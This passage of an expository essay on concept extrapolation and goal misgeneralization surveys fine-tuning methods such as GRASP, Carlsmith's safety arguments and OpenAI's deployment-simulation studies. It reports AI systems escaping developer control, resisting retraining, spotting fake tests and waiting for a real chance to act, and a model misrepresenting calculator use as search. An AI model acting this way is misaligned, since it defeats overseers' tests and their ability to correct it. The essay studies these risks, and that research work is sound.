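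Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, agree that such methods reduce unwanted behavior but see two drawbacks. Somebody has to identify the concept first, and removing it altogether can harm the task if the model had a legitimate use for it. Their own method, GRASP, starts with an ordinary fine-tuning run. At each layer, the program finds the strongest single pattern in the change $\Delta W$ that fine-tuning made to the network's weights. The pattern consists of a direction $v$ in the layer's input and a direction $u$ in its output. The program then discards the first run and fine-tunes again from the start, removing the same pattern from every update $g$:

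$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top$$

The model keeps whatever use of the pattern it had before fine-tuning but can't add to it.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that this finds the unintended factor under three assumptions. The factor has to push the weights in the same direction in every example. The task has to be varied, so that its own effect is spread over many directions. And the factor has to push much harder than the task does, which they expect when the pairing of the two would surprise the original model. If $u_S$ and $v_S$ are the factor's true directions, then

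$$|u^\top u_S|\cdot|v^\top v_S| \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{2\,\|\mu_T\|}{\bar\alpha_S\sqrt{r_T}} - \text{a term that shrinks with more data}$$

where $\bar\alpha_S$ is the average strength of the factor's push, $\|\mu_T\|$ is the strength of the task's, and $r_T$ is roughly the number of separate skills in the task. A value of 1 would be a perfect match. With plenty of data, four skills and a factor that pushes ten times as hard as the task, the match is at least 0.9. If the factor and the task push equally hard, the guarantee falls to zero.

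In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, GRASP removed all the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused, and the model performed 98% as well on the task as it did after ordinary fine-tuning. In a much smaller chat model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP cut misaligned answers to about a fifth. In another test, training on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users had shifted a model's answers on unrelated political topics. GRASP cut that shift by more than half, and the model's financial advice improved.

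These are strong results for a method that needs neither target samples nor a description of the problem. But GRASP identifies the strongest pattern, which isn't always unwanted. Two developers with the same model and data would get the same pattern, even if one wanted to keep it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that developers inspect the pattern and use their knowledge of the subject to decide whether to remove it.

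*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related technique that requires more foresight. It uses "persona vectors", directions that a program extracts from a written description of a trait. Adding the vector during fine-tuning can prevent an unwanted change in personality, because the model doesn't have to move in that direction to fit the data. This works only if someone has thought to describe the trait.

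### Broader training data

Developers could instead try to broaden the training data so that new situations differ less from it. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a post by a former neural network researcher, argues that "outside the training distribution" is too crude a category, and compares the training data to an island. Suppose a network has learned to recognize forks with three to five tines. A similar fork seen from a familiar angle is at the edge of the island. A fork with six tines is in a bay, because it is unfamiliar in one respect but surrounded by training data in the others. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is far out to sea. If the network had trained only on forks with three and five tines, a fork with four would be in a lake.

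The post proposes filling in the lakes and bays for AI systems that may face high-stakes decisions. For example, developers could train a system on scenarios in which a user argues persuasively that the system should copy itself out of its developer's control, or in which the system realizes that it could influence people to run the world differently. They would also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the length and setting of each scenario.

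Changing the training data clearly works once someone has identified a problem. The language model Tülu 3 tends to add "I hope it is correct" when it answers two-part math questions. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces this to the model's training examples for such questions, where the phrase was common. When the researchers removed the phrase from all of those examples, the model never used it. Changing how many examples contained the phrase changed how often the model used it.

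Broader data can sometimes correct problems that nobody has identified. Suppose that an unintended feature with two values matches the label in all the existing data but varies at random in new labeled examples. The chance that it matches the label in all of ten new examples is $2^{-10}$, or about 0.1%. But if the feature always matches the label in the data that developers collect or generate, even a million new examples won't separate the two. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* makes the similar point that shifts with unobserved causes can persist in large and diverse datasets.

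The main weakness is the scenarios that developers don't think of. The post's example is an otherwise well-behaved AI that one day notices that humans are only a small fraction of the beings it could help or harm. Developers could add this case now that someone has thought of it, but they would also have to decide on the right answer.

The post also acknowledges finding little research that tests broader training directly on alignment. It warns that the approach could backfire if developers train a capable system to reach conclusions about its goals that conflict with the rest of its training, because the system might later reject those conclusions after further reasoning.

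### Learning from inputs as they arrive

A system could also adapt once it meets the new situation. In *test-time training*, the network learns a second task that needs no labels, such as detecting which way up an image is. When a new image arrives, the network trains on this task with that image before classifying it. This should help if both tasks need the same features, as when an unfamiliar camera changes the look of every picture. But the extra training can't determine what a label means. Faces and words both show which way up an image is, so training on a smiling face marked SAD could improve the network's use of either.

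Tent, a method from 2021, uses the network's own confidence instead. For two classes, if the network gives "happy" the probability $p$, the *entropy* of its answer is

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

which is highest at 50% and zero when the network is certain. Tent adjusts a small set of the network's parameters to reduce the average entropy on each batch of new inputs. This can work well when the network is mostly right but has become less sure, for instance because the images are blurred.

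Entropy doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Write $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the network's score for "happy". Then

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

so reducing the entropy of a single answer pushes a positive score up and a negative score down. If a network gives an unsmiling face marked HAPPY a 70% chance of being "happy", Tent pushes it toward 100%. Other images in the batch could outweigh this effect, but they also push toward whatever the network already believes. A developer who wanted an emotion detector would end up with a more confident mistake.

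The network can also reach zero entropy trivially, by giving every input the same answer with complete certainty. Limiting which parameters can change makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, and the risk is greater when a batch is small or contains mostly one class. Errors can also build up as the network adapts to its own mistakes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) associates this drift with continuous streams of data.

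Neither method keeps a second candidate hypothesis, so neither can identify which images to ask about. HyRe comes closer, as it reweights many heads during deployment, but it needs labels to reweight them.

### Working from a single image

Aligned AI wants a system to reinterpret its goal as new data arrive and to ask a person when several goals fit. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* presents HappyFaces as a simplified version of this process, in which the algorithm retrains once on the whole unlabeled set. The ultimate aim is a method that can work from a single image, or from one the system has predicted but not seen.

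None of the methods described so far has reached that aim, and the losses of DivDis, D-BAT and ACE help explain why. With only one image, DivDis's mutual information is zero whatever the heads answer, because there is no way to tell whether their answers vary together. The default version of ACE rounds the number of images it selects down to zero, and the pooled version always selects the image, whether or not it is cross-type.

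D-BAT's loss can be computed on a single image, and Pagliardini and colleagues list being well defined on small batches as one of its advantages. But a second model could achieve a low loss by memorizing that image and giving the opposite answer to the first model's, without learning anything about expressions.

A person can see the ambiguity in a single image of a smiling face with the word SAD on it because people already treat faces and words as separate things. A method would probably also need to separate them beforehand. The features that SHIFT finds might make this possible, because a program could check whether the features behind a classifier's answer conflict in a new image after always agreeing in training. The SHIFT experiments didn't test this.

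DiffDiv comes closest to working from predicted images, since it generates new combinations before anyone has observed one. But it used 3,000 generated images rather than one, and most of its classifiers still relied on the shortcut.

### Who or what must anticipate the new situation?

| Substitute | Assumption in place of target samples | Who or what must anticipate the new situation |
|---|---|---|
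| Small adversarial changes | Nearby inputs differ in meaningful ways | A search program |
| DiffDiv | The new situation recombines familiar features | A diffusion model, through its mistakes |
| Input-gradient diversity | Different gradients mean different concepts | The training process, which must produce the right rule before a person chooses it |
| SHIFT | The model represents the unintended feature separately | A person, who must know which features are irrelevant |
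| GRASP | The unintended factor is the strongest pattern in the change | Nobody, if the assumption holds |
| Broader training data | The important features vary in the new data | Developers, except for features that vary by chance |
| Test-time training and Tent | The network is already mostly right | Nobody, but the system adapts only once the situation has arrived |

SHIFT requires foresight that is easier than the kind broader training needs. A person can know that gender is irrelevant to being a nurse without ever picturing a male nurse, so one judgment covers many situations nobody has imagined. This works when the concept is settled and the classifier has learned the wrong feature. It wouldn't have helped with the definition of death, because a doctor in 1900 who inspected a classifier's features would have judged the heartbeat relevant and kept it.

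## What does the assumption mean for an advanced AI in a truly novel situation?

A doctor in 1900 couldn't have collected records of heart transplant patients, because there weren't any. AI developers can also lack samples from a new situation for other reasons, and the reason determines whether they could get any in time.

### Five kinds of novelty

Some situations are common in use but happen to be missing from the training data. In the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, gives the deliberately silly example of an AI system that has never dealt with a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, in training or testing. Developers can easily get samples of such situations from the system's first days in use or, even earlier, from people using a previous version, so ACE and similar methods suit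 this case well.

A rare situation may already exist and still be missing from any sample that developers can realistically collect. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A random sample of a million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing it. Developers could search for such cases or write them, but only if they knew what to look for.

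Other situations arise only from what the system does or becomes able to do. On AXRP, Armstrong described a version of HappyFaces in which an AI produces images itself and gets its reward from the labels "happy" and "sad". The AI then learns to change the text on its images, and unsmiling faces marked HAPPY appear for the first time. Nobody could have collected such images earlier, although a thoughtful developer could have imagined them. The consequences of abilities that no system has yet are much harder to imagine. *Broadening the training set for alignment* uses the two-tined wooden fork, far out to sea, as an analogy for training a chatbot and hoping that it generalizes to running the world.

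A situation can also be so dangerous that nobody could correct the first mistake. Suppose a system gets a real opportunity to copy itself to computers outside its developers' control. The developers want to know beforehand whether it would decline, but the only direct way to find out is to give it the opportunity. They might get samples of what such a situation looks like, but they can't safely observe what the system would do in it.

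Finally, a situation can be conceptually new, so that even people have no settled answer. In *Beyond the human training distribution* (2021), Armstrong imagines an AI chief executive that has learned from examples of good and bad business decisions to maximize a company's share price. It avoids the obvious failures, such as hacking the stock ticker. Instead, it has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, as companions and personal assistants. Shareholders receive the prototypes at their annual meeting. The public objects, the government bans further production, and the company closes. As the AI planned, this leaves the shareholders with the only such bears in existence, which bring them status and are excellent at managing their social media accounts.

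Armstrong separates two problems in this story. The first is that the AI has replaced a high share price with a different benefit to shareholders. People can assess this unexpected change by comparing what the bears are worth to their owners with what the shares were worth. The second problem, whether anyone should make such bears, is harder. Most people have never considered it and would have to reason from cases they know, such as pets, servants or the use of human tissue. Their answer might depend on which comparison came to mind first. Armstrong thinks people's judgments in such cases rarely fail disastrously, and that a superintelligent AI would need the same skill because its plans would constantly raise such questions.

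Anyone could write a hundred stories about the bears today, so samples are easy to get, but the stories would have no correct labels. The formal definition of concept extrapolation assumes a human concept that labels every input correctly, and no such concept exists yet for the bears.

### Generalization without room for mistakes

Carlsmith calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI system a genuine option to go rogue and succeed. Developers can safely train and test the system only on other inputs, but it has to behave well on the dangerous ones too. If it seizes control, developers can't fix the error and try again. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the most fundamental problem in giving AI systems safe motivations.

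The challenge might not be so hard on its own. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had one. Engineers also got the Moon landing right on the first attempt. And a system has to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every possible one.

The problem is harder with AI because developers may be unable to tell whether the system is behaving well, or to correct it when they can tell it isn't. They understand little of how it works internally, and it may be trying to mislead them. For concept extrapolation, the most important difficulty is that they also have limited access to data.

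Some of the data don't exist yet, such as inputs from a world in which someone has cured cancer. Other data are scarce because each example takes months or needs expensive equipment, so developers can test a few cases but can't train on thousands. The supply of safe inputs also shrinks as systems become more capable. A long conversation is a safe test for most chatbots, but it might not be for a system that could manipulate almost anyone. In the extreme case, developers would have no safe way to study a new level of ability before they had to rely on it.

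In the football example, testing on other inputs is probably good enough if the system isn't deceiving its developers. Carlsmith imagines a button that would give the system more computing power, which would help with almost any task. Developers want to make sure that the system doesn't press the button when it first meets a Dolphins fan. They could train it to leave the button alone, keep fans of three other teams out of the training, and check that it also leaves the button alone with them. There is no special reason to expect Dolphins fans to be different. Forming candidate hypotheses on one hospital's images and testing them on another's follows the same design. With dangerous inputs, developers may have no comparable group to hold back, because the opportunity that makes those inputs dangerous is absent from all the safe ones.

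Carlsmith's argument is about systems that act, which leaves some room for methods that use unlabeled samples. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE need examples of dangerous situations. Developers could safely write thousands of descriptions of an AI with an open escape route and use them to train candidate reward functions that cannot act. But the descriptions would cover only situations that someone had thought of, and an acting system might treat a real opportunity to escape differently from a written one.

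### Soares and Bensinger against Armstrong and Gorman

Soares expects what he calls a *sharp left turn*, a point at which an AI's abilities begin to generalize far beyond its training but its alignment does not. In 2022, he and his colleague Rob Bensinger debated with Armstrong and Gorman whether concept extrapolation could help, and Soares published the exchange.

Armstrong's business plan began with selling companies software that acts cautiously and asks for guidance in ambiguous cases. Once the software was widely used, Aligned AI would gradually upgrade it into a full alignment method, ideally before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI).

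Bensinger replied that making an image classifier more cautious has little in common with making an AGI safe. He compared the two tasks to building a safe bridge and a safe elevator. He added that calling the classifier "aligned" might give researchers a false sense of progress on the original problem. He agreed that someone would have to solve value extrapolation eventually, but thought the current bottleneck was understanding what goes on inside AI systems.

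Gorman accepted that aligning an AGI isn't just a larger version of making today's systems reliable. But nobody knows when or where superintelligence will arise, so she argued that researchers need to scale the problem down to something they can start on now. She thought some of the methods might carry over to AGI, and called this a hopeful statement.

Armstrong's main answer was that an AI's reward function should update whenever its model of the world does. Gains in ability would then lead immediately to gains in alignment, "or at least alignment changes". He also saw an algorithm's queries as a new form of interpretability. If it requests a label for a smiling face marked SAD, people learn which features it is comparing without knowing how it represents them.

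Soares wasn't persuaded. He considered asking for labels on ambiguous data a shallow idea that was still worth implementing, and called it "a nice extra saving throw" (in role-playing games, a last roll of the dice to avoid harm). He thought it would help developers specify a goal if they already knew how to make a very capable system pursue a chosen goal, but he didn't see how it would help them make the system pursue one.

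The two sides were partly answering different questions. Armstrong and Gorman asked how a system could work out what its goal should become, while Soares asked what would make the system adopt that goal. The CoinRun experiment didn't address Soares's question, because the researchers could retrain their agent with the reward they had chosen. That might not be possible with a system that had learned to resist retraining.

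Armstrong relies on human answers less than the exchange suggests. On AXRP the same year, he said that asking a human is a practical stopgap for current systems but "is ultimately not going to work". He thought it mattered more to have the right extrapolation among the candidates. He said most of the problem is already solved if an AI is hesitating between making videos of happy people and making actual people happy.

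How much either proposal could achieve depends on the kind of novelty:

| Kind of novelty | Asking for a label | Updating the goal with the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Common in use | A few answers can settle the meaning | Recent inputs supply the samples |
| Rare | Works if the system notices a single conflicting case | Needs a method that can learn from very few cases |
| Created by new abilities | Works if the system asks before it uses the ability | Needs samples no later than the ability itself |
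| Too dangerous for a first error | Works if the system asks before it acts | Needs the right candidate before the first real case |
| New in concept | Makes people decide, since they have no existing answer to report | Needs a way to choose among reasonable successors |

Armstrong and Gorman have the better case for situations that are common in use, because ambiguous data don't go away when a system becomes more capable. A method that handles such data should therefore stay useful, contrary to Bensinger's comparison with bridges and elevators. But Soares is more persuasive about sudden new abilities. All the methods tested so far received their unlabeled samples before they had to perform, whereas a sharp left turn might bring the new situation and the power to do damage at the same time.

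Much therefore depends on how suddenly abilities grow. Carlsmith argues that developers don't have to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in one leap, and that each generation of AI only has to behave well enough to help make the next one safe. He also advises them to improve a system only where it has no dangerous options, and to test it thoroughly before giving it any. Most people would trust a kind, honest friend not to rob them if given the chance, but they should be less sure if the friend had just taken an untested drug that increases intelligence.

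If developers can follow this advice, they will have the time Armstrong's proposal requires to collect samples after each gain in ability and before much depends on it. But Carlsmith isn't sure that studying safe inputs, however thoroughly, could reveal everything that might go wrong, particularly when abilities are also increasing.

### Can tests stand in for real use?

Developers who can't sample a dangerous situation could try to stage one, for example by making a system believe that it could escape when it couldn't. Carlsmith calls this a "fake rogue option." If it worked reliably, it would solve much of the problem. He doesn't think developers can count on it, because a system more intelligent than they are might recognize the fake and wait for a real opportunity. A world with much more advanced technology would be especially hard to fake.

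Current models can tell many tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) had 12 language models read 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and answer up to five questions about whether each one was a test. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

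Such scores depend partly on which AI model wrote the replies. Li and colleagues found that this accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings of real conversations, and they adjusted the scores to reduce the effect. Every judge rated one Claude model's replies as the most like real use. A simple probe of models' internal activity could also separate test prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers.

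Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognize a test, and a model can recognize one without behaving differently. But OpenAI's alignment researchers write that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of tests that judge alignment by behavior. Telling a model that it is in real use doesn't solve the problem. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models falsely told this still put the probability that they were being tested at between 15% and 55%.

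Staging tests more realistically may not help with the most important situations. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models. A well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

Test recognition creates its own complete spurious correlation. If every labeled example looks like a test, the rules "behave well" and "behave well if this looks like a test" both fit all the labels. Unlabeled tests can't separate the rules either, because the cross-type inputs are the ones that look like real use, so the mix rate among tests is zero. To separate the rules, DivDis, D-BAT and ACE would need samples from deployment or imitations that the model can't distinguish from real samples.

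### What developers have learned by sampling real usage

OpenAI now makes such imitations from past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Other models checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

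The simulated conversations pass for real ones. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

OpenAI reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15. When a kind of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

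The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation's software and the real product's. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked from one release to the next therefore mattered fairly little.

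Replacing recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The older samples, which came from a different product, were clearly worse but still informative. Similarly, D-BAT kept part of its advantage when its unlabeled images came from outside the test distribution.

Simulation is harder when a model can act. If an unreleased model worked on live systems, it could cause the harms that its developers want to forecast. For coding tasks, Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the responses of files, programs and networks. When the second model had access to the original code and records of earlier responses, a third model did no better than chance at telling the imitations from real responses. Simulation can therefore work for ordinary tasks, where developers have plenty of real examples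 to copy, but they have no such examples for an AI's first real chance to escape.

The method also can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. And releasing a model changes how people use it, especially if it can do new things. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what models can do, which is the change that worries Soares.

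Developers can find other problems only after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse and work out whether the model was to blame. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data but didn't specify whether to delete only certain cells or entire rows. The model wrote a macro that deleted entire rows and included no backup. The user ran it and reported losing all their data.

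Both readings fit the request, and the model only needed to ask which one the user meant. The judge identified the mistake only because the user had complained.

### Gradual and reversible shifts

The methods make the most sense when a situation changes gradually and people can undo mistakes. In that case, depending on deployment data does little harm because the data keep arriving. A method such as ACE could search the new data for features that have begun to vary separately, even if the developers hadn't foreseen the change. The system would act cautiously wherever its candidate hypotheses disagreed, and a person would decide between them.

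On AXRP, Armstrong suggested one form of caution, which is to combine the candidate goals so that none of them does very badly. For two candidate reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ with positive values, the system would maximize

$$\log R_1 + \log R_2$$

This sum falls without limit as either reward approaches zero, so the system would avoid sacrificing one goal entirely for the other. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that two candidate goals might be exact opposites, such as wanting a bank balance to be high and wanting it to be low, which leaves no outcome that both favor. Armstrong agreed that the approach doesn't really work for directly opposed goals and described it as a placeholder rather than a full method. He expected most real cases to involve goals that can coexist.

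Caution can also reduce performance, as in CoinRun, where the prudent agent got fewer coins than the one with a human answer. It also requires a safe way to wait for a reply, which is possible when writing a macro but not when a car on a highway can't simply stop.

Detection has to be fast enough to limit the damage. Suppose a system handles $N$ inputs a month, and the share that are cross-type starts at $q_0$ and doubles every month. By the time this share reaches $q_T$, the system has handled about

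$$N\,\frac{q_T - q_0}{\ln 2}$$

cross-type inputs under its old rule. With a million inputs a month and a starting share of 0.1%, the share takes over six months to reach 10%, the lowest mix rate at which Daniels and colleagues tested ACE. The system would have handled about 143,000 cross-type inputs by then. A method that worked at 1% would need a little over three months and 13,000 inputs. Either might be acceptable for sorting photographs, but thousands of deleted worksheets would not be. If a single error is irreversible, detection has to work on the first case, before the system acts.

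The right hypothesis also has to be among the candidates. If every candidate would delete the entire row, they all agree, so the system has no reason to ask.

People then have to answer correctly, which is easy for an unsmiling face marked HAPPY but much harder for a plan that no human fully understands. Carlsmith worries that developers could quickly lose the ability to judge AI behavior even on safe inputs. They could use other AI systems to help, but he doubts that this would work across a large gap in ability, and asks whether a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate research in string theory. Wrong answers would do harm, because the system would learn from them.

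Careful people could give opposite answers about the teddy bears, and the same person might answer differently after hearing the story told another way. Someone would have to decide whose answer counts and how long to deliberate. If the company had already made the bears, the system couldn't wait for that decision.
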